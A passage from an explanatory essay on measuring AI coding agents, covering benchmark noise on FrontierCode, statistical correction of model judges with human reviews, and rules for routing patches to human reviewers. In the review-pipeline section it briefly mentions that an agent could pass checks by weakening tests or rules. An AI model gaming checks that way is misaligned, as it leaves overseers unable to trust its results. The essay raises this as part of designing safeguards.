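| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 25.3 |
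| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | – |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score in the November table, but it may not lead the benchmark, because the table omits Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Cognition includes in the accompanying chart.

Version 2.0 separates the models much more clearly than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to about 28. The wider spread doesn't show that the ranking is right, since an arbitrary criterion that some models happen to meet would also spread them out.

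### How much of the ranking is noise

Cognition's published score tables have no error bars. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* gives an idea of how wide they should be. With 100 tasks, its 95% intervals were 3.3 to 5.5 points either side of the score when they included variation from the choice of tasks, but 0.4 to 1.9 points when they included only variation between runs. Running the same tasks more often would therefore help very little. Adding criteria to each task wouldn't help much either, because those criteria all grade the same patch.

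On 50 tasks, the wider intervals would grow by a factor of √2, to between 4.7 and 7.8 points. Claude Opus 4.8's 7.1-point lead over GPT-5.5 on Diamond is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

Comparing two models task by task is more precise, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. Even so, Vrdoljak and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish Claude Opus 5.5 from GPT-6 Astra on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, where their scores differed by 3.6 points. Their gap on FrontierCode 2.0 was 2.7 points in October. If their scores varied as much from task to task there as on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, confirming a gap that small would take more than 400 tasks. The zeros in FrontierCode's scores probably make the variation larger. Opus's lead of about 17 points over Grok 4.7 is much less likely to be due to chance.

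Choosing each model's best reasoning setting adds a small upward bias, which grows with the number of settings because each one is another chance at a lucky score. If the run-to-run standard error is one point, the best of five equally good settings will look about 1.2 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 for the best of two. Cognition could avoid this by choosing the setting on one batch of runs and reporting the score from another.

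### Private tasks and an interested owner

Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private so that models can't memorise the solutions, a problem that badly damaged SWE-bench Verified. But this also prevents outsiders from inspecting the criteria or weights. OpenAI found hundreds of broken tasks in its audits of other benchmarks because it could read them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* compromises by publishing 24 tasks and holding back 76. Publishing even a dozen full FrontierCode rubrics, with the patches that passed and failed them, would let other maintainers judge whether the blocking criteria make sense.

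Secrecy matters more because Cognition sells its own coding models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the model by citing its score of 50.0% on version 1.1, which is within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's score, at a much lower cost. Still, the results don't look rigged in Cognition's favour, because Cognition also published the version 2.0 results, in which SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models compared.

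The successor, SWE-2.1, is harder to interpret. It scores 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, far above Kimi K3.1's 19.9%, but 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, below Kimi's 59.7%. It may be better at producing mergeable code, or its developers' knowledge of what FrontierCode rewards may have influenced its training. The scores alone aren't enough to tell, but an independent organisation could write new tasks in the same style and check whether the advantage remains.

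The launch post's main accuracy claim is also unclear. Lu and colleagues write in one place that FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors, which include false negatives, than other leading benchmarks. By Datacurve's estimates, most of SWE-Bench Pro's errors are false negatives, so cutting only the false positives by 81% would lower total errors from 32.5% of attempts to about 25.6%, a 21% reduction. Both claims can be true only if false negatives fell by a similar proportion. Lu and colleagues attribute the result to an analysis of agents' runs, but they don't explain who decided which verdicts were wrong or how many runs they examined.

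### Would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode's score is supposed to predict whether a maintainer would merge a patch, so the obvious test is to compare it with maintainers' actual decisions. Lu and colleagues report no comparison with later blind decisions by maintainers, and Cognition doesn't appear to have published one since. Maintainers wrote the criteria, which is better than inheriting tests from an old patch, but writing criteria is different from reviewing an unfamiliar patch and deciding whether to merge it.

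According to Cognition's October post, the reference solution differs from the patch that the project originally accepted in 80% of version 2.0 tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says its audits often found subtle faults in the original patches, including a security vulnerability that it reported to the maintainers. Correcting these faults improves the reference solutions, but it may also make the benchmark stricter than maintainers are in practice. Grading the original patches would show how often this happens, because FrontierCode would give a zero to any that failed a blocking criterion, even though a maintainer had merged it.

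Cognition could test this directly by repeating METR's blind review with about 100 patches that passed FrontierCode and 100 that failed, again including human patches. The reviewers should be maintainers of the same projects who hadn't written the rubrics. If they accepted 80 of the 100 passing patches, the estimated precision would be 80%, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

The failing group should include plenty of patches that missed only one blocking criterion, because their scores depend on whether that criterion is blocking or weighted. If most reviewers would merge the patch with the split log messages, the criterion it missed should be weighted.

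## Estimating average quality from a small human-reviewed sample

An evaluator may need to report what share of several thousand patches maintainers would accept, but reviewing even 200 takes them a long time. A model judge can grade all the patches, and people can check some of its verdicts.

Suppose a model has written 2,200 patches. The evaluator picks 200 at random for human review and runs the judge on everything:

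| Patches | Judge accepts | Reviewers accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 unreviewed | 60% | unknown |
| 200 reviewed | 61% | 42% |

The judge accepted 60% of 2,000 patches, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. That standard error covers only sampling error in the judge's own acceptance rate, which is about 19 points above the reviewers'. Grading a million patches would shrink the standard error almost to zero but would not reduce the bias.

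The reviewers' 42% doesn't have this bias, but it comes from only 200 patches. Its standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200), or 3.49 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 49%.

### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. Let $f$ be the judge's verdict on a patch and $Y$ the reviewer's, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. With $N$ unreviewed and $n$ reviewed patches, the estimate is

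$$\hat\theta = \bar f_N + (\bar Y_n - \bar f_n)$$

Here the estimate is 60% + (42% − 61%) = 41%. The first term is the judge's average on the unreviewed patches, and the bracket is the human average minus the judge's average on the reviewed ones.

To see why this removes the bias, let $p$ be the judge's long-run acceptance rate and $\theta$ the reviewers'. Both samples come at random from the same source, so on average the first term equals $p$ and the bracket equals $\theta - p$. Their sum therefore averages $\theta$, however bad the judge is. If the judge accepted everything, the estimate would be 100% + (42% − 100%), which equals the reviewers' 42%. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

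The two terms come from separate patches, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}$$

When there are many unreviewed patches, the second term dominates. The difference $Y - f$ is −1 when the judge wrongly accepts a patch, 1 when it wrongly rejects one, and 0 when it agrees with the reviewer. If the judge wrongly accepts a share $a$ of all patches and wrongly rejects a share $b$, the variance of the difference is $a + b - (a - b)^2$.

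The judge in the example might wrongly accept 22% of all patches and wrongly reject 3%. The table compares it with a better judge:

| | Judge in the example | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly accepts | 22% | 6% |
| Wrongly rejects | 3% | 2% |
| Variance of $Y - f$ | 0.214 | 0.078 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 3.45 points | 2.27 points |
| Human reviews needed for the same precision without a judge | about 205 | about 470 |

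The first judge agrees with reviewers on 75% of patches, but 2,000 of its verdicts improve the estimate only about as much as five extra human reviews would. The second agrees on 92% of patches, and 2,000 of its verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 270 extra human reviews.

The reviewed patches must be a random sample. The judge's errors on patches that seem risky, which reviewers may want to check first, are a poor guide to its errors on the rest. The sample must also exclude any patches the evaluator used to tune the judge's prompt, or the correction will be too small.

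### Giving a weak judge less weight

The correction can also make an estimate worse. If the first judge wrongly accepted 24% and wrongly rejected 5%, the standard error would be 3.73 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that, when unreviewed patches are plentiful, the correction helps only if the variance of the judge's verdicts is less than twice their covariance with the human verdicts. With its original error rates, the judge in the example barely meets this condition, since the variance is 0.238 and twice the covariance is 0.268.

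Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda(\bar f_N - \bar f_n), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for the first judge is about 0.51, which makes the estimate 41.5% and lowers the standard error from 3.45 to 2.96 points. At this weight, using the judge improves precision as much as adding about 78 human reviews, instead of five. Halving the weight halves the useful signal but leaves only a quarter of the variance that the judge's verdicts add.

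With the best weight, the variance depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of verdicts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right)$$

The correlation is about 0.56 for the first judge and 0.84 for the better one. Running the first judge on a million patches would lower the standard error only from 2.96 to 2.90 points. Lowering it further requires a better judge or more human reviews.

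The formula also helps in planning how many reviews to collect. An evaluator who expects an acceptance rate near 42% and wants a margin of plus or minus three points needs about 1,040 reviews without a judge. With plenty of judged patches, that falls to about 720 with the first judge and about 305 with the better one.

In large samples, the tuned version is never less precise than the human reviews alone, but in small ones it can be, because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same few reviews. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that for normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is about 0.24 with 20 reviews and 0.07 with 200. Yes/no verdicts aren't normally distributed, so this threshold is only a rough guide for them. Judges whose scores correlate with people's at 0.02, as some did on Python readability, would need about 2,500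 reviews to help at all.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

An older method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, starts from two error rates. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good patches that the judge accepts, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad patches that it rejects. The algebra is the same as in the earlier correction for maintainers who refuse good patches and accept bad ones:

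$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the judge's acceptance rate. With $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad patches among the reviewed ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

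In the example, the first judge agreed with reviewers on 78 of the 84 patches they accepted and 72 of the 116 they rejected. Its sensitivity is 93% and its specificity 62%, which gives an estimate of 40% with a standard error of 5.7 points, much larger than the standard error from the reviews alone. The method uses the 200 reviews only to estimate the judge's error rates and makes no direct use of the reviewers' 42% acceptance rate. It also divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, here 0.55, which magnifies every error in the numerator.

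In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples Rogan and Gladen's method is less precise than the plain prediction-powered correction unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, using 10% of the votes as human labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan and Gladen's method, 35 to 44 with the plain correction and 27 to 30 with the tuned correction.

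Those results don't show that the judges were worth using. Even with only about 41 to 49 human labels per comparison, a standard interval from those labels alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven judges was good enough for Rogan and Gladen's method to beat human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both for the method to do so, even with unlimited judged items.

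An important advantage of Rogan and Gladen's method is that it still works if the reviewed patches have a different acceptance rate from the patches in the report, as long as the judge's error rates are the same. For example, an evaluator might reuse the 200 reviews for a new model. If reviewers would accept 70% of its patches, the judge would accept about 76%. Subtracting the old 19-point difference would give 57%, while Rogan and Gladen's formula would correctly give 70%.

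A judge's error rates may well depend on which model it is judging, for instance if one model writes more persuasive comments. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

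Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. The tuned prediction-powered estimate had the right sign but was too high, at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends checking each model's error rates before sharing them across models, but this doesn't guarantee a correct result. On maths questions, the check showed no clear difference in error rates between the models, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

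### Sampling across the judge's scores

An evaluator can also use the judge before the review, to plan a stratified sample. The evaluator divides the patches into groups (strata), has humans review a random sample from each, and weights each group's average human score by the group's share of all patches.

In the example, the judge accepts about 1,320 of the 2,200 patches and rejects 880. The evaluator could review 120 of the accepted patches and 80 of the rejected ones. If reviewers accept 64% of the first sample and 8% of the second, the estimate is 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 8%, or about 42%. The standard error is about 2.95 percentage points, almost the same as with the tuned correction, because both methods use the same information. Stratifying is simpler because it doesn't require estimating a weight for the judge.

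More reviews should go where reviewers' verdicts vary more. The best number of reviews for group $h$, known as the Neyman allocation, is proportional to $N_h S_h$, the group's size times the standard deviation of its human verdicts. Here that means about 145 reviews of accepted patches and 55 of rejected ones, which lowers the standard error only slightly, to 2.86 points. The evaluator must still weight the groups by their original sizes. A simple average of the 200 verdicts would give about 49%, because the sample overrepresents the group with the higher acceptance rate.

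Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested these choices on human judgements of chatbot answers and of whether cited evidence supported an answer. They divided items into ten groups by judge score and sampled each in proportion to its size. On the chatbot data, sampling without these groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. With the groups, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

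Allocating reviews unequally was riskier. When Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to decide which groups of answers got more reviews, the error fell by up to 49.5% for some question-answering systems but rose by 71.7% for another. For that system, the highest-scoring group received five reviews instead of 25 because the judge was almost certain about it, but people rejected 23% of the group's answers.

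When a pilot used some of the reviews to find the most variable groups, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 91% of repetitions, partly because the early verdicts influenced their own weight in the final average. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten groups, or fewer if the budget is small, and sampling them in proportion to their size. For code, it also makes sense to stratify by project, since the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments varied widely between projects in METR's data.

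### When the reviewers make mistakes

These methods estimate reviewers' judgments, which may differ from whether the patches are good. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements, and treat the judgment they reach as the truth.

Suppose reviewers accept 90% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. If half the patches are good, the mistakes cancel out and reviewers accept 50%. But if only 10% are good, reviewers accept 18%. A perfect judge would report 10%, and the correction would add eight points to match the reviewers. More reviews would narrow the interval around 18% without fixing the error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which adjusting a model's predicted probabilities to match human labels makes them less accurate about the true labels.

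Differences in strictness between reviewers add uncertainty that the variance formula leaves out. If reviewers' personal acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four reviewers has a standard error of about five points, which shrinks with more reviewers but not with more patches per reviewer. Combined with the tuned estimate's 2.96 points, the total standard error is about 5.8. Randomly assigning patches to reviewers at least keeps a strict reviewer from lowering one model's score more than another's.

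For the same number of reviews, reviewing 400 patches once gives a more precise average than reviewing 200 patches twice. Having a second person review perhaps 50 of the 400 is still worthwhile, because single reviews can't show how often reviewers disagree. Correcting for mistakes that reviewers share requires patches already known to be good or bad.

### Reporting the interval

A useful report for the first judge might state that reviewers would accept about 41% of the patches (95% interval 36% to 47%, from the tuned correction) and that the judge alone accepted 60%. Fiedler recommends also reporting the method, the number of human labels, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes.

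The formulas above treat the 2,200 patches as a sample of everything the model might write. If the report concerns only those patches, the evaluator already knows the reviewers' verdicts on 200 of them, so the uncertainty is smaller. The standard error from the reviews alone falls from 3.49 to 3.33 points.

The formulas also assume that patches are independent, which is often untrue because benchmarks run several attempts at the same issue. If the 200 reviewed patches are four attempts at each of 50 issues, and verdicts on the same issue correlate at 0.3, they carry about as much information as 105 independent patches. A bootstrap accounts for this correlation by repeatedly drawing whole issues at random, with replacement, and recalculating the estimate, then using the spread of the results to set the interval.

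Intervals based on a normal distribution can also fail when disagreements are rare. If the judge and the reviewers agreed on all 50 patches in a sample, the estimated variance of $Y - f$ would be zero, even though a true disagreement rate of almost 6% would produce that result about 5% of the time.

Comparing two models takes more reviews than scoring one. If each model has a separate sample of 200 reviews and each estimate has a standard error of 2.96 points, the difference has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a gap of less than about eight points could be due to chance. Reviewing both models' patches for the same issues usually reduces that error.

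The best sampling plan for estimating individual scores may not be the best for identifying the top system. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 250 labels per system, allocating reviews by the judge's confidence made the estimates more accurate for 13 of 19 systems. But it identified the best system in 97.2% of repetitions, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling.

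## Deciding which changes a person must review

A maintainer with 50 patches waiting has to decide which ones to read, and a model's average acceptance rate doesn't distinguish between them. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the main bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the agents themselves wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits from the finding about review capacity. Developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, according to 82% of respondents, but 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

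### A working order

It makes sense to run the cheapest and most repeatable checks first, so that nobody spends time on a patch that doesn't compile:

| Step | What passes | What goes back to the author | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build, tests, static analysis, fitness functions | Patches that pass every required check | Any failure, with the tool's output | The maintainer responsible for the check, with a written reason |
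| 2. Model judge with a rubric | Patches with no clear failure; uncertain ones go to step 4 | Clear failures of a blocking criterion, with the line responsible | A reviewer, if the author disputes the verdict |
| 3. Routing rules | Patches that no rule selects, which merge after a delay | Nothing; selected patches go to step 4 | Any reviewer, who can stop the merge |
| 4. Human review | Patches the reviewer accepts | Patches that need changes | A second maintainer |

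Authors can't waive checks on their own patches. A patch that changes the tests or rules should always go to a person, because an agent could otherwise pass by weakening them. Patches to sensitive code also go to a person, even if the judge approves them.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system called RADAR. For AI-written patches, it first excludes open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting rules and patches from sources that Meta hasn't approved. A statistical model then estimates the risk of an incident. Patches from the most trusted sources qualify if they are in the safest 50%, while others usually have to be in the safest 20%. Finally, a language model reads the patch. It can approve the patch only if it classifies every part as safe, for example as the removal of unused code, and rates its own confidence at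 8 out of 10 or higher. Patches that fail any step go to a person. The rest wait for a set time, during which a reviewer can still reject them.

The default is stricter for human-written patches, and only the safest 5% can merge without waiting for human review. Some of these are reviewed after they merge, while the very safest need no human review. The author can always choose to wait for a reviewer.

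### What reading costs

Reviewing a patch is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the time it takes:

$$p \times d \times C > t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the patch contains a serious fault, $d$ the chance that a reviewer finds it, $C$ the cost of missing it and $t$ the review time.

Suppose ten of 1,000 patches still contain a serious fault after the automatic steps. A review takes 20 minutes and finds half of these faults, and each missed fault costs 40 hours of work. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. With a risk score that good, the costs would be:

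| Policy | Review time | Faults missed | Cost of missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 hours | 10 | 400 hours | 400 hours |
| Review 100 at random | 33 hours | 9.5 | 380 hours | 413 hours |
| Review the riskiest 100 | 33 hours | 7 | 280 hours | 313 hours |
| Review everything | 333 hours | 5 | 200 hours | 533 hours |

Reviewing the other 900 patches would take 300 hours and catch two more faults, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more harm than losing 150 hours of reviewers' time. A leak of customer data could easily do that much harm, but a misaligned button wouldn't, so different parts of one product need different rules. The calculation leaves out code that works but is hard to maintain, and what reviewers learn by reading.

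### Routing by risk

The simplest risk rule is to list the sensitive code that a person must review. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should review any change to payment logic, authorisation rules, database schemas or shared interfaces, regardless of who wrote the change. Public interfaces belong on the list because other people's programs depend on them, which makes a bad change hard to undo.

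A list of sensitive files misses risky changes made elsewhere. For example, a patch to a shared date library can change customers' bills without touching a billing file. Teams can use a dependency graph to add the code that sensitive files rely on, but in a tightly connected system this may select nearly the whole codebase.

A learned risk score can detect less obvious patterns, but in Meta's example 40% of the incident-causing changes are still outside the 10% of all changes with the highest scores. The score also doesn't predict poor design, only incidents. Patches like the stdlib-js one that duplicated an existing function could all get low scores, and a project that merged hundreds of them unread would slowly become harder to change.

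### Routing by the judge's confidence

Another rule sends people the patches on which the judge has low confidence. This works only if the judge's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that language-model judges overestimate how often people will agree with them, and developed a way to choose a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee.

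The evaluator first collects human verdicts on a calibration set of patches and chooses a maximum disagreement rate, such as 10%. Starting from a very strict confidence threshold, the evaluator counts how often the judge disagrees with people on patches above it and calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. The evaluator then lowers the threshold step by step, stopping before the upper limit exceeds 10%. For 90% confidence, the judge can disagree with people on at most five of 100 patches above the threshold. If the judge never disagrees, the evaluator still needs at least 22 patches.

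Jung and colleagues tested this on choices between two summaries, using 500 calibration items and repeating the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits:

| Method | Share of items judged | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| Trust GPT-4 when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Choose a threshold where GPT-4's observed disagreement is below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
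| Jung and colleagues' method | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Their method starts with cheaper models as judges and moves to GPT-4 only when their confidence is low. It estimates confidence by having a model imitate several human annotators and measuring how much the imitations agree. To maintain its guarantee, the method left 44% of the items without a verdict, and in code review those would go to people.

Later methods are designed to reduce that share or improve the confidence estimate. *SCOPE* (2026) has the judge compare each pair in both orders, and *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses several judges. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), when the judge's confidence is low, it searches the web before flagging the item for human review, although the experiments excluded flagged items.

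*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns against treating its guarantees as proof of correctness. They cover agreement with people on items like those in the calibration set, so a new coding model could invalidate them. The disagreement rate could also be 10% on average but 40% on security patches. If confident approvals lead to automatic merging, the evaluator should calibrate on accepted patches alone, because agreement on obviously bad patches can otherwise hide wrong approvals.

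A judge's confidence also doesn't account for information the judge never had. A judge that hasn't seen a library's existing helper function may be completely confident that a new function duplicating it is fine.

### Routing by disagreement

Essay scoring has a much longer history of using disagreement to decide when more review is needed. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) did this for the writing section of the GRE, a graduate school admission test. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes the rule. One person and ETS's program, e-rater, each scored every essay. If the two scores were close enough, the human score stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, adding another human score if those two differed by more than a point. The program's score never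 counted towards the result. An earlier ETS report, *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012), gives the threshold for calling a second person as half a point on a six-point scale.

Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005), in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, report a test of the idea on 5,950 people who had taken the writing section twice. It compared several ways of scoring one sitting with the full human score from the other:

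| Scoring method | Within half a point of the other sitting |
|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% |
| One person, checked by e-rater | 75.5% |
| Two people | 76.6% |
| One person's score combined with e-rater's | 77.7% |

The check sent about 15% of the essays to a second human reader. This added 2.6 points, about 70% of the 3.7 points that a second reader for every essay would have added.

Combining the scores did slightly better, and *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) later argued for doing so. Combining them is riskier when writers may try to fool the program. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes an early version of e-rater that gave its top score to an essay containing 37 repetitions of several paragraphs, while people gave it the lowest. That error would raise the essay's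 score if the program's score were averaged with a person's, but would only trigger another reading if the program's score were used as a check.

Other ETS results suggest that checking limits the harm from a bad program. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Breyer, Attali and colleagues, 2014), deliberately biasing the program raised the need for extra human scores by 5% to 8%, but the final scores agreed better with all-human scoring. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) found that e-rater and people gave different average scores to some demographic groups, but that the threshold kept this from harming test takers' results.

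The rule fails when both scores are wrong in the same direction. A confident comment in the code might mislead both the judge and the reviewer, and two judges built on the same model probably make many of the same mistakes. The scores should also measure the same thing. Passing tests don't contradict a judge's low score for variable names, so sending every such case to a person would waste time. There is more reason to ask for a person's review when two judges from different companies disagree about whether a patch fixes the issue.

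ETS's check still required a person to read every essay. Texas dropped that requirement for its school tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million written answers, of which 28.2% went to human scorers. The scoring program sent them answers on which it had low confidence, unusual answers and a random 10%. On short answers in the random sample, the program matched the final human score 87.1% of the time, while two people agreed 84.8% of the time. On low-confidence answers, the program's rate fell to 72.5% and the human rate to 78.9%. The answers selected for low confidence were therefore harder for both people and the program, especially the program.

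### What people and models find

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) examined 739 reviewer comments on 240 pull requests and found that 447 recommended an improvement. GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, reviewed the same files and made 45 of those recommendations (10%), or 103 (23%) if vaguer comments and different solutions to the same problem count.

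The model also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the reviewers had raised. Crupi and colleagues checked 292 of them and judged 115 meaningful, 68 not meaningful and 86 too generic to be useful. They couldn't assess the other 23. The meaningful share was 39% of the sample, or 43% of the comments they could assess. If the sample is representative, the model made about 470 meaningful comments that the reviewers hadn't, slightly more than the reviewers' own 447. One of the model's extra comments identified a bug where code meant to shorten a second list overwrote the first list instead. But someone would have to read about five of the extra comments to find two meaningful ones.

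Newer models find many more of the problems that people find. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Reviewers had caught half of them before merging, and people had reported the other half afterwards. In its top five comments, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs (79.6% of those caught before merging and 64.2% of those reported afterwards), while Claude Opus 4.6, about five months older, found 47.7%.

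Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. Both figures depend on the benchmark's design, which counts people as catching every bug in the first half and none in the second. The benchmark also leaves out bugs nobody has noticed and doesn't count false alarms.

The same problem affects their conclusion that people are better at finding maintainability issues and agents at finding severe bugs. A bug is in the second half only if someone reported and fixed it, which is more likely for a crash than for awkward code. The data therefore probably omit many maintainability problems that reviewers missed.

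Agents found fewer bugs in large patches, in patches that mixed several kinds of file, and when the fault wasn't visible in the changed lines. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on two private company codebases, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Patches like these are good candidates for human review even when the judge approves them.

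### When reviewers defer to the judge

Human review of a patch adds little if the reviewer just follows the model. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code with or without an automated review. According to Yang and colleagues, the automated reviews led developers to find more minor problems but no additional severe ones, and didn't save time. Crupi and colleagues add that developers focused on the places the automated review had flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere.

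Errors can also spread from one automated step to the next. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that links a patch to the wrong issue. If the patch's author approves the link without checking it, other agents may write a misleading summary and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

Texas avoids some of this by hiding the program's score from its human scorers. A code reviewer could record a verdict before seeing the judge's comments, then use them to check for anything the reviewer missed. This won't save reading time, but it keeps the reviewer's verdict independent of the judge's.

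An evaluator can measure how much reviewers defer to the judge by giving them patches with known faults that the judge approved, and showing the judge's verdict to a random half of the reviewers. If reviewers find 60% of the faults without the verdict and 35% with it, showing the verdict does more harm than good.

### Constraints or reading

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Quality* that agents produce too much code for people to read, so quality has to come from constraints such as tests, security scans and architecture rules. People would step in when these constraints break and otherwise focus on taste, intent and architecture. Osmani still reads some code, and accepts code that is neither read nor strongly constrained only when little is at stake, as in a prototype with no users.

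The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to anticipate a problem before writing a constraint for it. Reading the code also helps people understand the system. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners say about review, describes AI-written code as having no design rationale and no human author to ask, so reviewers have to reconstruct its intent. That makes reading slower, but if nobody reads the code, there may be nobody who can explain it when it has to change.

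*Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) provides some evidence for dividing review between people and automated tools. Cate had Claude turn one team's past review comments into 57 checks and apply them to about 500 recently merged pull requests. Claude found about 700 problems, 71% of which neither people nor review bots had raised. Human reviewers had raised 43% of the problems that needed judgement but only 5% of those that build checks or static analysis could catch. The 43% is probably too high, because the checks came from the reviewers' own comments. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that people shouldn't spend their time on problems that tools can catch.

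### Audits and later outcomes

Checking routing rules requires evidence from the patches that nobody reads. A random audit provides some by putting a few of these patches into the normal review queue without a label. Such audits are much better at revealing common maintainability problems than rare serious faults. In the earlier cost example, with 1,000 patches a month, auditing 5% of the 900 unread patches would take 15 hours a month. Reviewers would find a serious fault only about once every ten months, but if 15% of the unread patches duplicated existing code, each month's audit would include about seven of these duplicates.

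Teams have to detect rare faults from later outcomes, such as incidents and reverts (undoing merged patches). But only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisations track defects that reach production.

Cate traced 345 of the unraised problems forward. A bug fix or revert later touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for similar new code. These counts are too small to be reassuring, because they are compatible with anything from about 30% fewer fixes than expected to 80% more. The follow-up lasted two to 42 days and couldn't measure how much harder the code had become to change.

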